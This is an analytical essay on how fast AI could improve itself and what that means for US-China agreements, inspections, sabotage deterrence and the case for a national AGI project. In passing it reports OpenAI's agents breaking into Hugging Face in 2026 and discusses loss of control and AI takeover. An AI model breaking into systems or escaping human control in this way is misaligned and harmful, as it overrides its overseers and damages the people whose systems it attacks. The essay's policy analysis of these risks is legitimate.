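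AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, by their own accounts. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the company's models with human researchers at making research decisions. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

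OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

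These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

- **Returns to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is how much research effort increases for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks.
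- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** The index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The best available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff would have to be more than nine times as productive to reach 15% a point. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2–4% a point.

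The threshold is uncertain, however, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

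AI therefore seems to be speeding up its own development but not yet able to sustain the acceleration alone. Progress could still have become drastically faster since the summer, as Dario Amodei claims, because AI companies are also still adding chips and staff. Chan and colleagues agree that AI can't yet sustain the acceleration alone but think newer systems are getting close.

Forecasters disagree about how soon a fast takeoff might happen. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. His forecast is about what AI could do rather than how fast progress would go, so it is compatible with either of the earlier estimates.

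### Whether governments would notice

The first signs of a software explosion would appear inside AI companies, which use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration outside the companies to appear first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and software. Officials who saw a run of mathematical discoveries might reasonably conclude that AI was still poor at everything else.

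They would also have to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's note points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans. Under the broadest definition, it has already happened. Amodei wants American law to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, and an international agreement to do the same would need a test that both the American and Chinese governments could apply.

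The AI Futures Project considers three ways to judge how close AI is to automating coding: how much it speeds up programmers, how much money AI companies earn, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. Task length is easier to measure than the speed-up and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably.

A dramatic incident doesn't guarantee that people will recognize the danger either. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures republished in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.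 The US and China responded to that summer's events by planning an incident channel.

Christiano's views show that someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still consider it dangerous. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He expects much faster gains within a year or two, and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight needed to slow down again when it matters most.

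Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before they have proof. Companies would give governments and outside auditors standard measures, such as the share of research contributions made by AI and the rate of algorithmic progress. Auditors might work inside some companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Governments would consider limiting how much capabilities may grow within a given period, and develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

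The paper recommends that countries share information about incidents and negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development. It also suggests that they clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. It doesn't set a number for any of the limits. The paper warns that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

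### Why short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together

Forethought argues that short timelines come with fast takeoffs, partly because AI would automate the software loop first. It expects slower takeoffs in its 2035 and 2045 scenarios, when chip production is more likely to play a large part. Governments would then have more warning, and they might control human-level AI that could help them respond.

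Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed are also linked because both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project moved full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. If the speedup stays small after coding is automated, takeoff will be slower too.

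OpenAI's opposite view, that an early start means a gentler takeoff, depends on how many chips are available to run the new AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, there would be nearly 400 times as many chips in five years, and the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI could run today would become almost 8 billion. They wouldn't be 400 times as productive, since many would duplicate each other's work, but progress in the first months after automation could still be much faster.

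Which of the two arguments applies depends on why AGI is late. If it is late because research turned out to be hard, the same difficulty should slow the takeoff. If it is late because governments limited training while companies kept buying chips, research is no harder than before and there are more chips to do it with. Supporters of a treaty to delay AGI therefore can't assume that the takeoff will also be slower, unless the treaty limits chips as well.

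### Agreements possible in two months, one year and five years

Suppose governments become alarmed on the day AGI arrives and the point of no return comes with superintelligence. The table compares what they could complete in between, based on the speed of past agreements and Guest's estimates.

| Type of agreement | Two-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Only if it already works | Yes | Yes |
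| Shared testing standards | Only if both sides already use similar tests | Probably a voluntary version | Yes, with time to revise them |
| Joint slowdown of large training runs | A promise between leaders, checked by whatever each side can already observe | Only if the text and inspection methods are ready | Possible from a standing start |
| Verified halt, including limits on research | No, unless already in force | Very unlikely | Possible, but inspections could come too late |

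Two months is less than half the time states needed for the Chernobyl conventions. In a takeoff that short, leaders could activate an existing agreement or announce a temporary stop, but they couldn't set up a new inspection system. Under Guest's estimates, a new agreement on training would have less than a 1% chance of being signed in time if states had one year. More preparation could raise that chance, because his estimates assume that only a little of the work is done in advance.

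If takeoff lasts five years, states that negotiate seriously have about a 70% chance of signing an agreement in time, or about 60% if they reserve six months for enforcement. But both figures assume talks start on the first day. If a five-year takeoff accelerated in the same pattern as the 17-month one, the speed of AI progress would take about two years and nine months to double. Governments that waited until then to start negotiating would have a little over two years left and about a 9% chance of signing in time.

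## How takeoff speed affects whether an agreement holds

Governments that sign in time still have to keep the agreement, perhaps for decades. No court can force the United States or China to comply, so each will keep to a limit on AI only while doing so looks better than breaking it. Takeoff speed affects both how much a state could gain by getting ahead and how long the others would have to stop it.

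### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would almost always prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they bluff about their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a bargain they prefer to war, but one will have a reason to break it later and nobody can make it comply.

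The commitment problem is most serious when one state is gaining power quickly. A rival that never expects to be attacked may still attack now, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the balance has shifted. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia would still have had good reason to press its interests there. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

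Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Two states share a stream of benefits, and state 1 is growing stronger. Bargaining fails if

*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

*M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what each state could expect to get by fighting at time *t*. *B* is the value of everything they can divide from then on, and *δ* is how much they value a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. The left side is the growth in what the rising state can get by force, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would waste by fighting. So a peaceful bargain fails when power shifts by more in one period than a war would waste.

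Suppose two states have 100 units to divide in each of two years, and value both years equally. A war destroys 10% of everything left, and the winner takes the rest. In year one, the rising state would have a 20% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 36 to it and 144 to its rival. The surplus is the 20 units the war would destroy.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance of winning a war in year two | 50% | 90% |
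| What it could expect from fighting in year two | 45 | 81 |
| Most it can credibly leave its rival in year two | 55 | 19 |
| Most its rival can get peacefully over both years | 155 | 119 |
| What its rival can get by fighting in year one | 144 | 144 |
| Growth in the rising state's power (surplus: 20) | 9 | 45 |
| Result | A bargain is possible | The rival attacks in year one |

In the fast case, the rival attacks even if the rising state offers it all 100 units in year one. Both would do better than in a war if the rival got 150 units over the two years and the rising state got 50. But the rising state could then keep at most 50 of the 100 units in year two, when it could expect 81 from a war. The bargain breaks down once the rising state's chance of winning a war in year two exceeds about 62%.

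Powell also gives a simpler version for states that bargain indefinitely, care about the future almost as much as the present, and face a single lasting shift in power. The declining state then attacks if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 10% of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 25%, the rise must exceed 33 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, which suggests that two nuclear powers would not start an all-out war for this reason. They might still try something less destructive, such as sabotage.

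Governments have considered attacking a rising rival and decided against it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States didn't attack, even though it expected Soviet nuclear forces to grow.

### The value of a short lead

Agreements between states often survive because the parties will meet again, and a state that cheats would lose the others' cooperation later. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show when this fails. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future meetings doesn't deter either of them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

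AI could put states in that position if it gave one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. It describes a "power shift problem", in which the consequences that discourage a government from breaking its word today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. It also describes a "type shift problem", in which leaders and their aims change, so a president may not keep a promise that a predecessor made sincerely.

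A fast takeoff makes a short head start more valuable. At today's pace, a state that cheats for three months gains three months of progress. If AI research moved ten times as fast, the same three months would yield two and a half years of progress at today's pace. While its rivals caught up to that point, the cheating state would advance much further.

A decisive advantage may not be possible. Its holder would have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level, which Patell and Guest think would require several demanding technical conditions. A rival might therefore doubt that such an advantage is possible, and might also doubt that the United States is close to one or would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gave each of these three possibilities a 50% chance, it would see about a 13% chance of the worst outcome, in which all three are true. If a visible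 fast takeoff raised the first two to 90% and left the third at 50%, the figure would rise to about 41%, even though American intentions had not changed.

Experts disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war. But it suggests that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

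### The detection test

A state that suspects a secret project may abandon an agreement even if nobody is cheating. Each side therefore needs to know that it could catch and stop a cheat before the cheating paid off. Breakout time is how long a party that leaves or cheats on an agreement needs to gain a dangerous capability. The agreement protects its parties only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

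Response time includes the time a response takes to stop the project or cancel out its advantage. A government can announce sanctions in a week, but they may take a year to work.

The table compares two ways of enforcing a limit on training, using illustrative times.

| Stage | Half-yearly inspections, then sanctions | Continuous monitoring, then a shutdown planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice suspicious activity | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
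| Confirm a breach | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Decide what to do | 12 weeks | 1 week |
| Make the response work | 40 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **86 weeks** | **7 weeks** |

If breakout takes three years (156 weeks), both systems pass. Even the slow one has 70 weeks to spare, enough for a failed inspection and a long dispute over the evidence. If breakout takes three months (13 weeks), the slow system fails by 73 weeks, and a cheating state could finish before inspectors noticed anything. The fast system passes with six weeks to spare, but a government could use up that margin by delaying inspectors' access. If a state withdraws openly, its rivals don't need time for detection and confirmation, but they still need time to respond.

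Confirming a breach could take longer if a company broke the limit without its government's knowledge. Other countries may not believe the government when it says it didn't know. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Detection also depends partly on luck. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a hidden project in any given month, and a response takes two months. With a three-year breakout time, they have 34 months to find the project and about an 83% chance of succeeding. With a three-month breakout time, they have one month and a 5% chance. The same inspectors could therefore deter most cheating in a slow takeoff but almost none in a fast one.

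Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a state has hidden 1,000 H100 chips. Running at full speed, the chips would take about three years to train it. If the state's existing AI found a training method ten times as efficient, they would take less than four months. This is a reason to stop AI development before systems can automate research, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. A state that cheated would then have to build the automated researcher first, which would give inspectors more time.

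### Whether higher stakes make inspections acceptable

A fast takeoff makes cheating on an agreement more rewarding, but it also makes the agreement's collapse more dangerous. If both sides abandoned their limits, developers might have only months to solve alignment, and either country could lose control of its own AI. Governments that understand this may accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

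Suppose inspections would leak secrets, and a government counts that loss as one unit of harm. If it thinks an unrestrained race would do it ten units of harm, it should accept inspections only if they reduce the chance of a race by more than ten percentage points. If a race would do 100 units of harm, a reduction of just over one point is enough. MIRI reasons in much the same way when it accepts leaks to avoid a race. Under its draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do more of the checking and allow fewer inspections.

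The higher stakes may also discourage cheating, depending on how confident a government is that it could control the AI it built. Suppose compliance is worth zero, and successful cheating is worth 100 units if the government keeps control of its AI and −1,000 if it doesn't. Cheating then has a positive expected value only if the government is more than about 91% confident of keeping control. If it thinks losing control would be only as bad as −100, the threshold falls to 50%. So a fast takeoff can make an agreement more stable between governments that mainly fear AI and less stable between governments that mainly fear each other, though neither side can inspect what the other believes.

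Greater willingness to accept inspections does not make an inspection system quicker to build, so higher stakes help most when governments foresee a fast takeoff and accept inspections before it starts.

### The rival AI deployment problem

Suppose no working agreement exists, and a government receives convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government fears how the rival will use it. Some researchers call this the "rival AI deployment problem". The government can acquiesce, reach an agreement with the rival before deployment, or threaten coercion.

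Giving way avoids an immediate conflict, but the rival alone then decides how carefully to test its AI and what to use it for. Great powers don't usually accept such threats to their position, though the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war.

An agreement before deployment could forbid use of the AI until its developers had shown that it was aligned, and could then limit what they used it for. Most governments should like the safety condition, since nobody gains from an AI that no one controls. Limits on use are more difficult. Medical research is easy to accept, but physics research could produce new energy sources or weapons. The rival would also have to keep its promise after AI had made it stronger, which is when the commitment problem makes promises least credible.

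States could instead restrict what the rival can do. They might run the project jointly, as they do with the International Space Station, or build controls that require both governments' permission for certain training runs. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival, whatever a later president wanted. They warn that some of the most effective mechanisms are speculative and depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Two years is also very little time to negotiate any of this, by Guest's earlier estimates.

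The third response is to threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military force. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges and delayed uranium enrichment, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A similar campaign against a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous, because each side might misjudge how the other would react.

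Takeoff speed determines which of these responses a government has time for. Sanctions and treaty talks take years, so they suit a slow takeoff. If a government learns of the danger two months before the point of no return, it can still acquiesce, improvise a deal between leaders, or attack. A cyberattack prepared in advance could take effect within days.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state wouldn't try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, at worst, physical attacks on data centres.

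Mutual deterrence could substitute for a formal agreement because it needs no ratification or international inspectors. It also avoids part of the commitment problem, since each side relies on its own ability to attack rather than on the other's promises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doesn't count the proposal as racing, because mutual deterrence would slow down both sides.

A state that relies on sabotage still has to detect a dangerous project and respond before breakout, without the other side's cooperation. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal for deterrence by sabotage acknowledges. Spies might miss a real project, or mistake a harmless data centre for one and provoke an unnecessary attack. A treaty at least gives a compliant state a way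 to prove that it is complying.

Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a country that fully automated AI research could leap far ahead of its rivals, possibly soon afterward.

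If that reply is right, states have a reason to deter each other, but deterrence is also harder. Suppose a rival needs three months to discover automated research, one month to confirm it and one month to carry out the sabotage. Those five months are fast enough if breakout takes three years, but two months too slow if it takes three months. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem because a country can retaliate with weapons that survived an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the other side gains its advantage.

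States that expect sabotage will also protect their projects against it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to launch missiles and would be dangerously unstable. A government would then have to choose between letting a rival's project continue and attacking a nuclear power. It could reduce this danger by sabotaging projects earlier, while cyberattacks still worked, but it would have weaker evidence that they were dangerous.

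## Why people who expect AGI soon split between a treaty and a national project

A government that trusts neither treaties nor sabotage might try to build superintelligence before its rivals do. The best-known argument that the United States should do so is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His forecast is much the same as that of many treaty supporters. He thinks that AGI is near, that takeoff may be fast, and that a small lead may become a decisive strategic advantage. He concludes that the United States needs a national project, led or backed by the state, to build AGI before rival states do, whereas MIRI concludes that nobody should build AGI yet.

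An example from *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, shows how people with the same forecast can reach opposite conclusions. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% chance of disaster and waiting a 20% chance, so it builds. If timelines, takeoff speed and the value of a lead stayed the same but it were only 70% confident of keeping control, building would carry a 30% chance of disaster and it would wait.

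### The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the essay's chapter *The Project*, he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for a decisive lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. A country with that lead might even defeat a nuclear power, if better sensors could find the nuclear power's submarines and mobile missile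 launchers. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very rapid.

In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories. He still expected China to compete, by building more than the United States and stealing what it couldn't invent. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Security at American laboratories was so weak that Chinese spies could steal their algorithms or model weights. A dictator with superintelligence would no longer need human soldiers or police, so he fears that no coup or revolt could ever remove one.

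He wanted the government in charge because he doubted that a start-up could keep out Chinese spies and didn't think a chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps working for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. This was mainly a prediction, because he thought officials who believed superintelligence was close would never leave it to a company.

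He also relies on the lead for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were trustworthy, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks that with a two-month lead, it would race ahead with no margin for safety.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see what they could gain by getting it first. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that broke a limit could gain a great deal.

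### How the forecasts have done

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found that most of the Aschenbrenner forecasts it checked about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track. *How did Leopold do* (2026), for which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, identified revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest figure in March was $60 billion.

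His political forecasts have been less accurate. Dubach found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. Some of the forecasts have deadlines in 2028 or later, so this could change.

But events have already tested part of the prediction. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help push Washington into a national project. In the three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government agreed to an incident channel with China, signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and created a task force. Hugging Face is less critical than a power grid, so a worse incident might still have the effect he predicted.

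There may also be less reason for a secret project than he thought. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI might be one component of thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools and infrastructure. Governments can keep military secrets in an industry like that without running all of it, as they do for most weapons.

### The danger of winning

Supporters of a treaty reply that whoever wins the race may be unable to control what they build. Scher and colleagues argue this because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment. Katzke and Futerman, who take no position on how hard control is, argue that anyone who believes AGI would give a decisive military advantage should worry more about losing control of it.

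They argue that the advantage requires AI to improve extremely quickly. If it improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before the leader pulled away. But rapid improvement makes control harder, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger one, and researchers have little time to find new methods. Losing control would also be worse, since a system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too.

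Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over other citizens, which would make a coup easier. Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue for a national project, because he trusts courts, Congress and the military chain of command more than a company's board. Katzke and Futerman doubt that those institutions could oversee a project that had to work quickly and in secret.

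They conclude that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. These are one state's payoffs in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The paper swaps the 0 and the 2, which must be a mistake, because with the printed numbers a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. With the corrected numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

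That low threshold depends on the payoffs. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 86% confident that its rival won't race. If it is sure that it could control superintelligence, and values winning alone at 12 instead of 2, it should race whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only for governments that already fear losing control of superintelligence or starting a war by building it.

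### The beliefs that produce the split

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the choice between a race and an agreement depends on four further beliefs. It counts losing control of superintelligence as 100 units of harm and assumes that the chance of losing control is the same whichever country builds it. It also assumes that if China breaks an agreement and isn't stopped, China builds superintelligence first.

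| Belief | A supporter of a national project might think | An agreement becomes better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner loses control | 10% | Above 39% |
| Chance that the United States wins a race | 90% | Below 57% |
| Chance that China successfully breaks an agreement | 50% | Below 21% |
| Harm from a Chinese victory, with control kept | 80 units | Below 14 units |

With the numbers in the middle column, the expected harm is about 17 units from racing and 41 from an agreement. The last column shows how far each belief would have to change, with the other three fixed, to reverse this ranking. Smaller changes are enough if two beliefs change at once. For example, a 25% chance of losing control and a 35% chance of Chinese cheating would make an agreement slightly better. The calculation leaves out the chance that a race leads to war, and including it would favour an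 agreement.

The two camps disagree about whether the winner could control the system. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is a serious problem that a government with a healthy lead could probably manage. In *Situational Awareness*, a blog post about Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this is where Aschenbrenner disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky's followers. Aschenbrenner worries much more that superintelligence will obey an authoritarian government than that it will kill everyone.

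*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* objects that his plan needs very quick scientific breakthroughs, including some on problems nobody has identified yet, from a field that has progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. The plan also needs a huge bureaucracy to act almost without error. A treaty depends on competent officials too, but most of them would be checking chips and data centres, which is easier than judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

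**How large and lasting the American lead is.** Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead. ChinaTalk estimates the present lead at six to seven months, so a single six-month delay for safety would use up nearly all of it. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee in November 2026, Republican chairmen described Chinese models as near the frontier and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

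The gap in computing power is larger. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, believes it remains significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The gap could matter more during a takeoff, because a country with more chips could run more AI researchers and might extend a six-month lead.

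Theft could cancel some or all of that advantage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to secure such a project, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If that is true, the United States can't count on a lasting lead until it improves security.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone could check China's compliance with a treaty. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout would be too easy. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. That is plausible for the first such project, but less so if better algorithms let a later one run in an existing commercial data centre.

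*Contain and Verify* suggests that poor secrecy could help an agreement. If the United States and China already spy on much of each other's AI supply chain, they would lose less by letting inspectors in. Locking down the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner demands, would therefore make an agreement harder to check, unless the new security measures allowed inspectors access.

People who expect AGI soon disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence and that it might behave responsibly, but he isn't willing to rely on that because he thinks a bad outcome could be permanent. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton for the opposite extreme. When physicists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery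 under the Nazis than risk ending humanity.

Most people in the dispute hold neither view, and beliefs about control often make the question of which country wins unimportant. The winner's character matters a great deal if it will keep control of its AGI, but hardly matters if it will lose control anyway.

### How competition changes the risks developers take

Developers also choose how much risk to take, and competition affects that choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

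A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster to the team when *e* is 1, while the team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already wins 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

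*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 50% |
| Three | 33% | 67% |
| Five | 60% | 80% |

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* set to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team takes risks to catch up. It rises to 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

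When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead makes caution possible. It also favours reducing enmity, since halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level when the lead is small.

A national project could change both the number of teams and the enmity. If it merged five teams into two but doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk in the table would fall from 60% to 50%. If it merged only three serious teams into two, with the same rise in enmity, the risk would rise from 33% to 50%. Merging American companies therefore helps most if many of them are close to AGI and the merger doesn't alarm China much.

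The model's result about information may not apply to a treaty. Inspectors would reveal how far each side had got, but a treaty could use that information to enforce a minimum level of safety. The model excludes this possibility because its teams can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The model also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams and leaves out war and theft. Its percentages aren't forecasts, but they show which changes make a race safer.

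### Lead first, or build together

Aschenbrenner would offer China an agreement once it was clear that the United States was going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China and other rivals would give up their own projects and accept safety rules. He compares this with the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries without the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power, and calls it the only path that has been shown to work.

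The nuclear record is less encouraging about rivals. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its Baruch Plan offered to put them under international control once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union opposed the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and it let those five keep their weapons. So the American lead helped keep smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons but didn't stop its main rival.

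The offer would also face the commitment problem, because China would have to trust an American promise of non-interference just as the United States became able to break it. China would be more likely to accept earlier, while it could still retaliate, but it might then also think it could win.

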